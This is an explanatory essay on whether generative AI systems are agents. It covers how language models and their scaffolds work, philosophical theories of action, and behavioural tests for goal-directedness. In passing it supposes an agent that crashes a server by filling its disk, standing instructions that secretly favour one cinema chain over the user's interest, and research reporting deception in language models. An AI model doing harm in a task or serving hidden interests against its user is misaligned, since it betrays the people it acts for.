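# Do generative AI systems count as agents? Goals, learning and comparisons with living things

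## What kinds of AI system are in question, and what does "agent" mean?

Generative AI systems are computer programs that produce text, images, computer code or other material after training on very large collections of examples. The best-known ones, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are built on a language model, which is a neural network trained first to predict the next piece of text and then, usually, to follow instructions. From about 2023, developers began to connect language models to other software, such as web browsers and programs that run code, so that a user could delegate a whole task. Companies sell these systems as "AI agents". *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) cites an estimate of $34 billion for annualised spending on AI coding applications alone in September 2026, compared with about $4.4 billion in 2025.

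The commercial label does not settle whether these products have agency, meaning the capacity to act rather than just being a place where events happen. Philosophers, biologists, computer scientists and lawyers disagree about that, partly because they use "agent" to mean different things and partly because they disagree about what acting requires. Several of their arguments depend on mechanical details, such as which part of the system changes during a task and which part selects the next step.

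### How a language model produces text

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes the probability of each possible next token (a word or fragment of a word). *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) traces this computation through GPT-3, a 2020 model whose successors largely keep its basic design, using the input "Elephants don't play". The program splits this text into five tokens and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary of 50,257. It then replaces each number with a list of 12,288 numbers that works like a position on a map, where tokens with related uses lie close together. It also adjusts these lists to mark the order of the words.

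The lists then pass through 96 blocks of arithmetic in sequence. In each block, an attention step mixes information between tokens so that, for instance, the numbers for a verb come to reflect a subject many words earlier. A feed-forward step then transforms the result again. At the end, every token in the vocabulary has a score. The softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities. The probability of token *i* is exp(*z*ᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(*z*ⱼ) over the whole vocabulary, where *z* is the score. If the vocabulary had only three tokens, with scores of 3 for "chess", 2 for "football" and 1 for "cards", their probabilities would be about 67, 24 and 9 per cent.

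The program draws one token at random in those proportions, adds it to the end of the text and runs the computation again on the longer text. It stops when it draws a special token that marks the end, or when it reaches a length limit. Because the draw is random, the same input can give different outputs.

### What training changes, and what stays fixed

The model's weights are the numbers that determine this arithmetic. GPT-3 has 175 billion of them. Training sets the weights in stages, and although the details vary between companies, *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes a fairly standard order.

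Pretraining starts from random weights. Given "Elephants don't play", an untrained network might rank "purple" as the most likely next word. The training text continues with "chess" (the phrase is the title of a robotics paper by Rodney Brooks), so the training program can measure the error. A standard measure is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct token. The error is about 6.9 if "chess" had one chance in a thousand, and about 0.7 if it had one in two. An algorithm called backpropagation then works out which small change to each weight would have lowered the error, and the training program makes those changes. GPT-3's training used about 300 billion tokens of text. This stage produces a base model, which can continue almost any text but has no particular tendency to do as users ask. Given a request for a cinema ticket, it may continue with the kind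 of sentence that follows such requests on web pages.

Instruction training uses the same error-correcting method on a much smaller collection of examples that each pair a request with a good reply. This changes the weights again, so that the model is likely to follow a request with a reply. Van Duijn and colleagues say that this stage also includes training in tool use and helps to establish the model's persona, the character its outputs portray, such as a helpful assistant.

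In reinforcement learning, the network produces an output, something scores it, and the training program adjusts the weights so that high-scoring outputs become more probable. The network has no example reply to imitate. The score often comes from a second network trained to approximate people's judgements. For mathematics and programming, an automatic checker can score a correct solution +1 and a wrong one −1. A common variant samples several answers to the same problem and rewards each according to how it compares with the rest. The weights therefore come to reflect how the model's own outputs scored, as well as the human writing used in pretraining. People who argue that these systems have goals can cite this as support.

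After training, a model's weights normally stay fixed. During use, what changes is the context, the text the model is given to produce its next output. Van Duijn and colleagues describe the model as a function, *f*(*p*) → *a*, from a prompt to an answer, with no memory between calls. A chatbot appears to remember the conversation because ordinary software feeds the earlier exchanges back in each time. Barandiaran and Almendros compare this arrangement to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and guides himself with notes and photographs. Worked examples in the context can also change the output without changing the weights, but whether that is the kind of learning agency might require is a separate question.

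### From language model to AI agent

A language model outputs only text, so it cannot buy anything. To turn it into an AI agent, developers add a scaffold, which engineers more often call a harness. This is ordinary software that feeds the model its text, runs its tool calls and stores its notes. Gunsilius and colleagues describe the central technique, tool calling, in which the model produces text in a prescribed format that names an action and its details. A separate program carries out the action, and the result goes back into the context for the next round. The model usually runs on a provider's servers, and the scaffold runs elsewhere.

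The control program can be very short. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026), which applies the loop used in coding agents to robots, describes it in a few lines. The program gathers the context, gets an output from the model, executes the tool call named in the output, appends the result and repeats, until an output contains no tool call. Barandiaran and Almendros list other things that developers add to this loop: longer-term stores of notes, prompts that ask for a plan first, rounds of self-criticism and exchanges between several models. These additions work by changing the text the model receives, though developers also train some models to plan and check their work.

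Suppose a user wants to see a film on Friday evening. The run below is invented but follows the pattern just described.

1. **Instruction.** The user asks for one ticket to a particular film, on Friday after seven, for no more than €15. The scaffold places this sentence in the context, below the standing instructions of the company that sells the product and a description of two tools. One tool searches cinema listings and the other buys tickets.
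2. **First output.** The model, run on that context, produces a line of text with the name of the search tool, the film and the date. So far there is only text.
3. **Tool call.** The scaffold recognises the format and sends the query to a listings service, whose computer returns two showings: 19:40 for €12 and 20:15 for €17.
4. **Result.** The scaffold appends the two showings to the context. The weights are exactly what they were at the start.
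5. **Next output.** The model, run again on the longer text, produces a call to the purchase tool with the 19:40 showing in it.
6. **Purchase.** The scaffold checks that the user has allowed payments, perhaps shows a confirmation button, and submits the stored card details. The cinema's computer issues a booking number, which the scaffold adds to the context.
7. **Stop.** The next output is a sentence that reports the booking and contains no tool call. By the scaffold's rule the loop ends, and the sentence appears on the user's screen.

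The model chose the 19:40 showing, within limits the user had set. Every effect on the world went through the scaffold, which would have had nothing to send without the model. So "the AI agent bought a ticket" does not identify a single component, and anyone who asks whether "it" acted has to say first what "it" is. Van Duijn and colleagues meet the same difficulty with systems that have a model criticise its own drafts, and they leave open whether the model or the harness does the reflecting.

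Gunsilius and colleagues, who study coding agents that analyse data, treat the whole system as the agent. They write it as a function *A*ᵣ(*D*, Ξ), where *D* is the data, *r* the instructions and Ξ the randomness. *A* includes the model, the scaffold, the tools and their settings. This lets them reset an agent and replay it from the same starting point, because the model keeps no trace of the earlier run. If somebody reset a ticket-buying agent after step 7 and gave it the same instruction, it could well buy a second ticket, unless its scaffold had saved a note about the first.

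### Three meanings of "agent"

Computer scientists use "agent" in the most permissive sense. In Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, an agent is anything that receives percepts from its environment and performs actions, and each agent implements a function from sequences of percepts to actions. The ticket system fits this definition almost literally. Its percepts are the user's request and the results the tools return, its actions are the tool calls, and its growing context records the sequence so far.

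That standard is easy to meet, and many computer scientists now use a stricter one. Gunsilius and colleagues report that current usage largely reserves "agent" for systems in which the model determines which actions to take and in what order. If a programmer has fixed the sequence in advance, developers call it a workflow. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of such systems, requires a closed loop organised around a task, in which feedback changes what happens next. This excludes both a single reply from a model and a fixed script. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, writes that "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal". An automated trading program follows a strategy that analysts wrote beforehand, whereas an agent in his sense generates its course of action after it receives the goal. The ticket system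 also fits this definition fairly well, since nobody wrote a rule for choosing between these two showings. However, Foster also asks for persistence over extended periods, and a purchase may take only a minute. His definition is meant to help engineers with problems such as runaway costs, and it would be equally useful for that if the "goal" were only a sentence in the context.

Philosophers use "agent" to mean something that acts, and they distinguish what an agent does from what merely happens to it. Wong, in *Interrogating artificial agency* (2025), compares a person who raises a hand in greeting with a person whose hand rises because a magnetic pulse has stimulated the brain. The movement may be the same in both cases. In Wong's view, Russell and Norvig simply assume that artificial systems act, a premise he calls "entirely undefended". A sceptic can reply that "the agent bought a ticket"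 is a manner of speaking, like saying that detergent cleans stains.

Wong separates the question of whether a given piece of behaviour is an action from the question of whether the system can act at all. Philosophers take for granted that healthy adults can act, but for software that question has to be answered first. In the ticket case, if a network fault submitted the payment twice, one could tell the second charge, a glitch, from the first, which resulted from the system's normal operation. One can also tell normal operation from malfunction in a dishwasher, so the distinction does not show that a system can act. Wong similarly argues that a system is not shown to be active in any substantial way just because one can tell the difference between outputs that come from learning and outputs that come from a faulty circuit. What more is needed depends on one's theory of action.

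In law, an agent is someone with authority to act for another party, the principal, and what the agent agrees to within that authority can bind the principal. An example is a purchasing officer who orders paper for a company. The ticket system resembles this case in that the user gave it a task and a spending limit, and it charged the ticket to the user's card. But the same facts also fit the description that the user bought the ticket through an elaborate order form. The mapping from percepts to actions is identical under both descriptions, so we cannot use it to decide which is right.

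The philosophical and legal senses of "agent" also differ. A bat that swerves after a moth plausibly acts, but it has no principal. Wong discusses a proposal by the information-systems researcher Pär Ågerfalk that would link the two senses for machines. It defines digital agency as the capability to act autonomously on behalf of people and organisations, which makes it dependent on human agency. Wong seems right to reply that, even if a machine's agency derives from ours, this definition assumes that the machine acts, which needs an argument.

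### The questions that decide the matter

Some of the disagreement is about goals. Chai and Railton (2025) observe in *Agency in Humans and AI* that people mostly set the end goals of present systems, while the systems form sub-goals and plans. In the film example, the user wanted to see a film, and the system came up with comparing prices while running its loop. Is finding a cheap enough ticket in any sense the system's own goal, or is the system only carrying out the user's goal?

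Learning is another point of dispute. Van Duijn and colleagues define agents partly by their use of feedback to adapt how they act. During the purchase, the listings changed the system's context but not its weights, so whether it meets this part of the definition depends on whether a change in context is enough.

Barandiaran and Almendros argue that an autonomous agent must be a product of its own activity and generate its own norms, as living organisms do, and that language models do neither. If software tries to book a film that is sold out, the user misses the film but the software loses nothing. They concede that it is hard to deny that such systems are agents if the mind is defined by how it processes information. This leaves open whether an agent must have something at stake in what it does.

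Agency may also be a matter of degree. Chai and Railton describe agents by how far they have each of seven capacities: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning, learning and autonomy. A motion-sensitive light switch has almost none of these capacities, while a driverless taxi has them to a considerable degree. If agency comes in degrees, we have to ask how much a system has, what kind it has, and whether it needs some minimum to count as an agent.

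Finally, it may be unclear on whose behalf the system acts. The user typed the request, but the company that sells the product wrote the standing instructions above it, which could favour one cinema chain over another.

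## What do theories of action require of an agent?

Philosophers' theories of action differ on whether things other than healthy adults count as agents, and three cases show where they differ.

The first example is a thermostat that switches the heating on when a room falls below 19 °C and off when it reaches 21 °C. The second is a company whose three directors vote on whether to launch a product. The third is a coding agent that can read, edit and run programs. A user tells it that an online shop is charging tax twice. It reads the shop's code, writes a short plan, deletes a line that adds the tax a second time and runs the tests. One test fails, so it changes another file, runs the tests again and reports that the fault is gone.

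### Acting for a reason

Elizabeth Anscombe argued in *Intention* (1957) that people act intentionally when the question "Why?" applies to what they are doing, in the sense that asks for a reason. Someone working a pump can answer that she is pumping water to fill the tank. If the pump squeaks and she says "I didn't realise I was making that noise", the question doesn't apply to the squeaking. She need not have gone through her reasons beforehand because, as Wong explains, they only have to be available to her. Anscombe also thought that the person pumping knows what she is doing without watching herself and working it out, as a bystander would have to.

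If we ask why a thermostat switched on, the answer will be either a cause (the room cooled) or the designer's purpose. The company comes closer to having a reason of its own, because its directors can say "we launched because the market was growing" as members of the body that decided.

If the user asks the coding agent why it deleted the line, it will output a sensible answer. But the scaffold gets that answer by feeding the session record back into the model, and a different model given the same record could probably answer just as well. The answer therefore resembles a bystander's explanation. Timaite and Castelle's *Agents without Agency* also calls the relation between such after-the-fact explanations and the earlier outputs dubious. The plan the model wrote before the deletion is better evidence of why the agent deleted the line, because it was in the context when the model produced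 the edit and so could have influenced it.

In "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), Donald Davidson argued that someone acts for a reason when a pro-attitude (a want, a sense of duty or anything else that favours the act) and a belief that the act will serve it together cause the act. Having a reason for the act is not enough. Suppose a director has two reasons to vote for a launch: it will help the company and it will increase her bonus. Either reason would make sense of her vote, but she votes for the launch only because of the bonus. On Davidson's account, the bonus is the reason for which she voted because her desire for a larger bonus and her belief that the vote would help her get it caused her to vote that way.

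Davidson also held that having an intention consists in having such a pair. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers of action now widely reject this and treat intentions as a distinct kind of state, with a special role in long-term planning and guiding action. For example, someone who has decided to move to Lisbon stops considering Madrid, even if she still wants to live in both cities.

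A thermostat's metal strip and its setting cause the switching, and one could call the strip a belief that the room is cold and the setting a want for warmth. Davidson would not have accepted this description, because he held that a creature can have a belief only as part of a large network of other beliefs. The company counts as an agent on this theory if a group can have attitudes such as beliefs and wants. For the coding agent to count, researchers would have to find that something inside it represents the duplicated line, that something favours a repair, and that the two cause the deletion, all of which they can investigate.

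Davidson found a problem with his own account. In his example, a climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and believes he could do this by letting go. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. As *On deviant causal chains* points out, the climber's belief and want both rationalise the loosening and causally explain it, but the causal chain seems wrong because he did not let go intentionally. The attitudes have to cause the act in the right way, and Davidson doubted that anyone could say in general what that way is.

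It is easy to build such a case for software. Suppose an operator tells a coding agent to shut down an old server. The model writes a plan so long that it fills the server's disk when the scaffold saves it there, and the server crashes. The plan caused the outcome it described, but most of us would call this an accident. So even with a complete record of what caused what inside a coding agent, we could not tell whether it acted unless we also knew which ways of causing an outcome count as acting.

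### Guiding what happens

Harry Frankfurt argued in 1978, against causal theorists, that whether a movement is an action depends on whether the agent guides it while it is happening, not on what came before it. An agent guides a movement if the agent is ready to correct it. A driver who lets her car roll downhill may touch nothing for a minute and still be driving, because she would brake or steer if anything went wrong. The climber was not guiding his fingers in this way, so Frankfurt's theory correctly implies that his letting go was not an action.

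Frankfurt used a spider to show that guidance doesn't need reasons or reflection. A spider walking along the ground is moving its legs. If a boy ties strings to the legs and pulls them in the same pattern, the legs move but the spider isn't moving them. Frankfurt thought we draw the same contrast between a person's actions and what merely happens to the person, and he concluded that intention cannot be the general mark of action. The lecture notes *Mind and Reality Lecture 12* question whether spiders really lack intentions, pointing to research on spider cognition by Robert Jackson and Fiona Cross. But even if some spiders do have intentions, we seem able to tell walking from being pulled along without first finding out whether they do.

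A thermostat also corrects deviations. Frankfurt replied to this kind of case with the example of a person's pupils. They adjust when the light changes, and the adjustment serves a purpose, but a mechanism in the eye guides it, not the person. This reply works only if we can already tell a whole agent from a mechanism inside it. Wong describes an attempt by the philosopher Tyler Burge to draw that line. For Burge, action is coordinated behaviour by a whole organism that comes from its central capacities and not just from a subsystem. On this basis, he counts even some single-celled organisms as agents.

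The coding agent corrected its course when the test failed. Whether that was guidance in Frankfurt's sense may depend on what produced the correction. Some scaffolds automatically repeat a failed command, whatever the task, which resembles a reflex. In the tax case, the model's next output took account of the failure, the plan and the code it had already read, which is closer to what Burge means by central control. The company also meets Frankfurt's condition if its directors follow the sales figures and would withdraw the product if necessary. These comparisons don't settle whether the coding agent is the sort of whole that can guide anything, because Frankfurt's theory presupposes an answer.

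### Explaining behaviour by beliefs and goals

Daniel Dennett avoided the problem of finding the agent inside the machinery by looking at how we predict what something will do. We can use the laws of physics (the physical stance), rely on what the thing is for (the design stance), or treat it as a rational holder of beliefs and desires (the intentional stance). In Wong's example of the intentional stance, we predict that a woman who likes Handel will buy a ticket when the opera stages *Orlando*, without knowing anything about her brain. For Dennett, a system has beliefs and desires if the intentional stance predicts its behavior well and the other stances would miss something.

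Dennett thought the patterns were real, though people often take his view to mean that agency depends only on the observer. Wong relays his example of Martian scientists who can calculate the path of every particle on Earth. They could predict the woman's movements but would miss the pattern that connects her buying a ticket online, by telephone or at the door.

In Wong's account, the design stance is enough for a thermostat, though Dennett allowed that a thermostat could be a limiting case with a handful of beliefs about the room. A company is easy to predict from its aims and its view of the market. Of the three, the coding agent may be the clearest success for this kind of prediction. Nobody can forecast its next tool call by working through billions of weights by hand, and knowing that it is a text predictor doesn't let us predict which file it will open. We can predict that if we assume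 it wants to find where the shop calculates tax.

The usual worry about Dennett's view is that it attributes agency too widely. In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel found that people readily described moving geometric shapes as agents. Dennett's followers can reply that describing the shapes this way predicts nothing that a simpler description would miss, and researchers have tried to make this test mathematically precise. Wong also thinks we would stop attributing agency to a system if we discovered that it had no plausible internal basis for agency, however well its behaviour fitted. A committed follower of Dennett would not, so the two disagree about what agency is even when they agree about everything the system does.

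In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit also require an agent to have two kinds of internal state. Representational states depict how things are, and motivational states specify how the agent would like things to be. The agent must also be able to process these states and act on them in its environment. List and Pettit don't specify what the states must be made of, because they want to know whether groups can qualify as agents.

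Suppose a company with three directors has a policy of launching a product if, and only if, the market is growing and the product is ready. Director A believes both and votes to launch. Director B believes that the market is growing but the product isn't ready, and director C believes that the product is ready but the market isn't growing, so both vote against. Two of the three directors therefore believe that the market is growing, two believe that the product is ready, and two oppose the launch. If the company adopted each majority view, it would contradict itself. If the directors instead voted only on the two premises and the company drew the conclusion from them, it would launch a product that most of them had opposed. List and Pettit infer that a group can be an agent with attitudes that we cannot work out from its members' attitudes one proposition at a time.

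A thermostat meets this definition only if its bent metal strip counts as representing the room. The coding agent's context, and the numbers the network computes from it, contain better candidates for both kinds of state. These states must also be consistent with one another, which the directors' votes were not.

### Agency without intelligence?

In "On the Morality of Artificial Agents" (2004), Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders set out to define agents without mentioning mental states, using three criteria. An agent is interactive, meaning that it and its environment can act on each other. It is autonomous, meaning that it can change its state without an outside event directly triggering the change. It is adaptable, meaning that its interactions can change the rules by which it changes state.

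A thermostat interacts with the room but isn't autonomous, because it switches only when the room's temperature changes or somebody adjusts it. A company meets all three criteria, including adaptability, since it may rewrite its own procedures after a bad year. Floridi and Sanders add that the answer depends on the level of abstraction, or which features of the system we choose to observe. A user sees the coding agent work through many steps unprompted and change its approach after a failed test. An engineer who looks at the weights sees a fixed rule and no adaptability. Both descriptions are correct, so anyone who asks whether the system is an agent must specify the level.

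In 2023 Floridi applied this way of thinking to ChatGPT and concluded that we had "liberated agency from intelligence", since such systems act successfully without understanding anything. Van Lier's *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency* gives a two-part reply to that claim.

Van Lier argues that language models do not produce meaningful text alone. A user writes the prompt, judges the result and asks for corrections, so on this view the agent is a collaboration between the model and an intelligent supervisor. This fairly describes how people used chatbots in 2023, but it fits the coding agent less well. The user wrote one sentence at the start and perhaps glanced at the result at the end, and in between the system used the tests to judge its own work. If one sentence of instruction makes an act collaborative, then an employee who fixes the same fault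 at a manager's request isn't acting independently either.

Van Lier also complains that Floridi's notion of an agent is too broad to explain anything. Floridi and Sanders do write that, on their opening definition, "there is no difference between Jan and an earthquake", where Jan is a human being. The complaint is somewhat unfair, since they offered that definition as a first step and added the three criteria because it was too broad. But the criteria still include much that many philosophers wouldn't count as agents.

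Van Lier proposes instead that an agent is something that things can be "up to". The idea comes from Helen Steward, who holds that an animal settles how it will do things, such as which way it goes to its food, within limits set by its nature and surroundings. Van Lier combines this with Edmund Husserl's phrase "indeterminate determinability" to say that agents follow stable patterns but can always diverge from them. A language model seems to qualify, because it samples each token at random from stable probabilities. I doubt this is enough, and van Lier leaves the question open. If a thermostat had a small random element that sometimes made it switch on at 18 °C instead of 19 °C, it would diverge from a stable pattern, but the temperature would be no more up to it than before.

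### Do language models have beliefs, desires and intentions?

For Davidson, Dennett, and List and Pettit, whether the coding agent counts as an agent depends on whether it has states like belief and desire. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein divide this question into whether language models have internal states that represent the world and whether they have stable dispositions to act.

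They answer yes on representation. One of their main pieces of evidence is an experiment by Li and colleagues (2023), who trained a language model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without the rules or any description of the board. The researchers then trained a probe, a separate program, to predict from the numbers inside the network whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or blank. The probe was wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time. A game of Othello can start with any of four moves, and when the researchers left all games with one of these openings out of the training data, the model still played those games as well as the others, which it could not have done by memorising games.

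A successful probe shows that the information is present, but that may not be enough for representation, since smoke also carries information about fire. Goldstein and Levinstein therefore consider four more conditions that philosophers have set for representation. The internal states should affect what the system does, support sensible reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and result from something like natural selection. They argue that language models meet all four. I think this is a good case that a network trained on text can represent what the text is about. It is weaker evidence about a particular belief in a particular coding agent, because the Othello model was trained only on Othello games.

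Goldstein and Levinstein reach no verdict on whether models have dispositions to act. They do not think that producing only text rules this out, since we could imagine a person who lived entirely through text and still had beliefs and desires. Coding agents strengthen the case, because they break a task into subgoals, write a plan, follow it and revise it when it fails. But Goldstein and Levinstein also point out that users supply the goals, that sessions start from a blank slate, and that several influences shape the behaviour without a clear order of priority. These include the original training, later fine-tuning, the company's standing instructions and the user's request.

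The objection that a coding agent starts each session as a blank slate is weaker when its scaffold saves notes from one session to the next. A mixture of influences does not by itself rule out agency, as the example of the three directors shows. A company can have one policy despite disagreement among its members, as long as it has a procedure for resolving conflicts. For a coding agent, this depends on whether training has given it a reliable way to resolve conflicts among its influences.

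Goldstein and Levinstein worry most about instability. A small change in a prompt's wording can lead a model to behave very differently, which makes it hard to see the behaviour as the pursuit of a single goal. They sketch two replies. Each conversation might create a separate agent, so that one wants to win at chess and another, the next day, wants to write a poem. Or a single steady goal, such as pleasing the user, might explain all the varied behaviour.

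The separate-agents reply works only if behaviour is stable within a session. If rewording the tax complaint halfway through made the coding agent abandon the repair, there would be no goal to attribute even for that hour. The steady-goal reply risks explaining too much, because almost any output could be an attempt to please somebody. To test it, we would have to say in advance what a system with that goal would not do. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest varying the prompts in strategic games to see whether a model's plans persist. They also think the question will be easier to settle for those who locate beliefs in internal states than for those who, like Dennett, rely on behaviour, because researchers can inspect everything inside a language model.

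Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that language models lack even the intentions needed to mean something by a word. Suppose Sita sees a baseball bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Her listeners can see that it is a baseball bat and naturally take her to be talking about that. Most people still judge that what she said is false, so her intention fixes what "bat" meant, even though her listeners interpreted it differently. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend this to all language. The same marks could belong to countless possible languages, and only a speaker's attitudes can connect them with one.

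These attitudes need not be conscious or elaborate. A speaker who says "bat" has the right kind of implicit intention if her concept of the animal explains her use of the word. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that language models have nothing equivalent. The model encodes "bat" as the same list of numbers whichever kind of bat the text is about, and it learns from training only which tokens tend to follow which. In their view, its sentences resemble an ant's trail that happens to spell out words in the sand. We pretend that a competent speaker produced the model's sentences, and the pretence is worth keeping up because it usually leads us to true beliefs.

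The claim about "bat" is true only of the numbers the model starts with. The attention steps then adjust these to the surrounding words, so the numbers for "bat" differ between a sentence about caves and one about baseball. Experiments like the one with Othello could test whether they differ in the right way. The claim about training is also open to dispute. Goldstein and Levinstein reply to arguments of this type that representing the world may be a good way to predict text about it.

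Another way to resist the conclusion comes from Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen, who argue that words can get their reference from the community that uses them. Someone who has picked up the name "Peano" from an unreliable web page can refer to the mathematician Peano, even if everything she believes about him is false. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that she must at least implicitly intend to use the name as others do. They also imagine a community whose language has the same grammar as English but very different meanings, and which produces texts with the same statistics. A model trained on those texts would end up with the same weights as one trained on English, so the meanings seem to make no difference to it.

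This thought experiment is less convincing when applied to a coding agent. Reinforcement learning can reward such a system for writing programs that work. If the programming language's commands did different things, training would reward different programs and produce different weights. So the meaning of a command, in the sense of what a computer does with it, affects the system.

Even if Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument about meaning succeeds, the coding agent may still do things, just as a spider walks without meaning anything by it. When the model outputs a command that deletes a line, the line disappears whether or not anybody meant anything. The argument would show that language models cannot assert or promise anything, which matters a great deal if one of them negotiates a contract. Showing that a coding agent cannot intentionally repair a program would require a separate argument.

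### Is agency a property of a system at all?

Timaite and Castelle, who draw on sociology and linguistic anthropology, think that agency comes about when people treat something as an agent and hold it to account. The same system may therefore be an agent in one setting and not in another. They think the theories discussed so far are mistaken to look for agency in the system or its behaviour, and would instead ask under what conditions people begin to treat something as an agent.

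Timaite and Castelle take their framework from the anthropologists Nick Enfield and Paul Kockelman, who describe agency along two dimensions, flexibility and accountability. Flexibility covers controlling one's behaviour, designing it for a purpose, and anticipating how others will react. Accountability covers being open to praise and blame, having the right to do something, and having a duty to do it. Timaite and Castelle compared six definitions of "agent" from 1990s computer science. All six included control and design, but only one, by Cristiano Castelfranchi, included any element of accountability.

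The company is an obvious agent on this view, since people sue companies and companies owe duties. Nobody seriously blames a thermostat. Timaite and Castelle suggest asking the coding agent's users whether they would blame it for a failure, given that it will not learn from the blame, and whether they would give it a present and expect one in return. They predict that talk of AI agency will make sense only once people or the law consistently hold these systems to account. California has already done something like this with driverless cars, by both granting and withdrawing permission for them to operate. Timaite and Castelle also warn that companies may call a product an agent so that blame falls on the product.

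The most serious objection is that people can be wrong about what is an agent. Heider and Simmel's viewers mistakenly attributed agency to shapes on a screen, but if agency consists in being treated as an agent, it is hard to see what their mistake was. Timaite and Castelle themselves rely on the possibility of such mistakes. They compare researchers who find "deception" in language models to Azande witch-doctors who use divination to uncover a hidden culprit, which is a criticism only if the researchers could be attributing something that isn't there.

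Timaite and Castelle could reply that a social practice has standards, by which one person's attribution may be wrong. But we change our practices in response to facts about individuals. If we learn that somebody pushed the man who broke the vase, we stop blaming him, because he did not control the movement. A regulator deciding whether to license a coding agent would likewise want to know what it does when a test fails. And Frankfurt's spider walks whether or not anyone holds it to account. Timaite and Castelle may well be right about how responsibility works and about the commercial motives for using the word "agent", but it does not follow that there is nothing in the system to find.

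Symons and Abumusab (2024) take an intermediate position in *Social Agency for Artifacts*, arguing that some AI systems are social agents because they respond to social norms and intervene in human relationships. They reject a single threshold between agents and everything else. Timaite and Castelle object that this still treats agency as something an individual has. Treating it that way may be an advantage, since it allows for people being mistaken about whether something is an agent.

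### Where the theories disagree

| Theory | Thermostat | Company | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anscombe | No | Yes, through its directors | Unclear: it gives reasons, but perhaps as a bystander would |
| Davidson | No | Yes, if a group can have attitudes | Depends on what causes its edits, and by what route |
| Frankfurt | No: a mechanism makes the corrections | Yes, if it would change course | It corrects itself, but is it a whole that guides? |
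| Dennett | Barely | Yes | Yes, where its behaviour is stable |
| List and Pettit | At most trivially | Yes | Probably, if its states fit together |
| Floridi and Sanders | No | Yes | Yes to a user, no at the level of the weights |
| Timaite and Castelle | No | Yes | Only where people hold it to account |

The disagreement about the thermostat is almost entirely about how to use the word "agent". Everyone knows how a thermostat works, and no experiment would change the mind of someone who wants to call it a minimal agent. Much of the dispute between Floridi and van Lier is also about the word, since they could agree on every detail of how ChatGPT produces text and still disagree about whether to call it an agent. The relational view is partly a proposal about the word too, since a court deciding who must pay and an engineer predicting what a program will do next could reasonably define it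 differently.

The coding agent is different, because people disagree about facts that they could discover. These include whether the plan it writes drives its edits or it would make the same edits if someone altered the plan, whether it keeps pursuing a goal when the wording changes, and whether anything inside it settles conflicts between its instructions consistently. Davidson, Dennett, and List and Pettit would all have to revise their verdicts in light of the answers. Even if they accepted the same results, Wong and a follower of Dennett might still disagree about what agency is, and in particular about whether well-organised behaviour is enough for it.

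## Can agency be detected from behaviour alone?

Several groups of computer scientists, many of them at Google DeepMind, have turned Dennett's intentional stance into mathematical tests for whether a system is pursuing a goal. None of the tests requires looking inside the system. One requires only a record of what the system did, while another requires experimenters to change its surroundings and see whether its behaviour changes. The tests give clear answers in small artificial worlds, but the answers depend on choices researchers make beforehand.

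### Agent or device?

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) compare two explanations of the same behaviour. They describe a device by how it reacts to each input ("if the temperature is below the setting, start heating") and an agent by what it tries to achieve ("keep the temperature close to the setting"). Any physical system can be described either way, so they calculate which description makes the observed behaviour more probable.

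Let *x* be the sequence of inputs the system received and *y* the sequence of outputs it produced. *M*_d(*y* | *x*) is the probability of those outputs if the system is a device, and *M*_g(*y* | *x*) is their probability if it is an agent. If both hypotheses start out equally probable, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | *x*, *y*) = *M*_g(*y* | *x*) / [*M*_g(*y* | *x*) + *M*_d(*y* | *x*)]

Each hypothesis is a weighted sum over many possibilities. *M*_d is the sum of *w*_d × *d*(*y* | *x*) over all the devices under consideration, where *d* is one rule for reacting and *w*_d is its weight before anyone observes the behaviour. Likewise, *M*_g is the sum of *w*_u × π_u(*y* | *x*) over possible goals *u*, where *w*_u is the goal's weight and π_u is the behaviour of something that pursues it fairly well. To allow for mistakes, Orseau and colleagues assume that an agent takes one of the best available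 actions with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε, and they average over different values of ε. In the ideal version of the test, each extra bit needed to write down a rule or goal halves its starting weight, so simpler ones start with more.

A falling stone counts as a device. Supposing that it "wants" to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, which Newton's laws predict directly. A thermostat is a borderline case because the device and agent descriptions are about equally simple. For the network that chooses moves in the Go program AlphaGo, the device description is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while the agent description is just that it wants to win.

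Orseau and colleagues tried the test on a triangle that moved around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. In this experiment, a device was a table of reactions to the triangle's last move and whatever was in front of it, while an agent had one of the balloons as its goal. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, its path had a probability of about 1 in 80,000 on the agent hypothesis and about 1 in 77 million on the device hypothesis, so the formula gives a probability of about 99.9 per cent that the triangle was an agent. When it ran in circles, its path was more than 200 million times as probable on the device hypothesis as on the agent hypothesis. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when it needed only 36, still counted as an agent.

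Another triangle set off towards the magenta balloon and then turned to the green one. If every agent had to keep a single goal, the device hypothesis explained this path better. Once the researchers allowed agents to change goals occasionally, the agent hypothesis did far better. The result therefore depends on which agents and devices the observer has thought of. For example, a triangle that turned whenever it met a wall was classified as a device when the only goals in the comparison were the four balloons. It could also be described as wanting to avoid walls. Orseau and colleagues accept this dependence and call the probability subjective.

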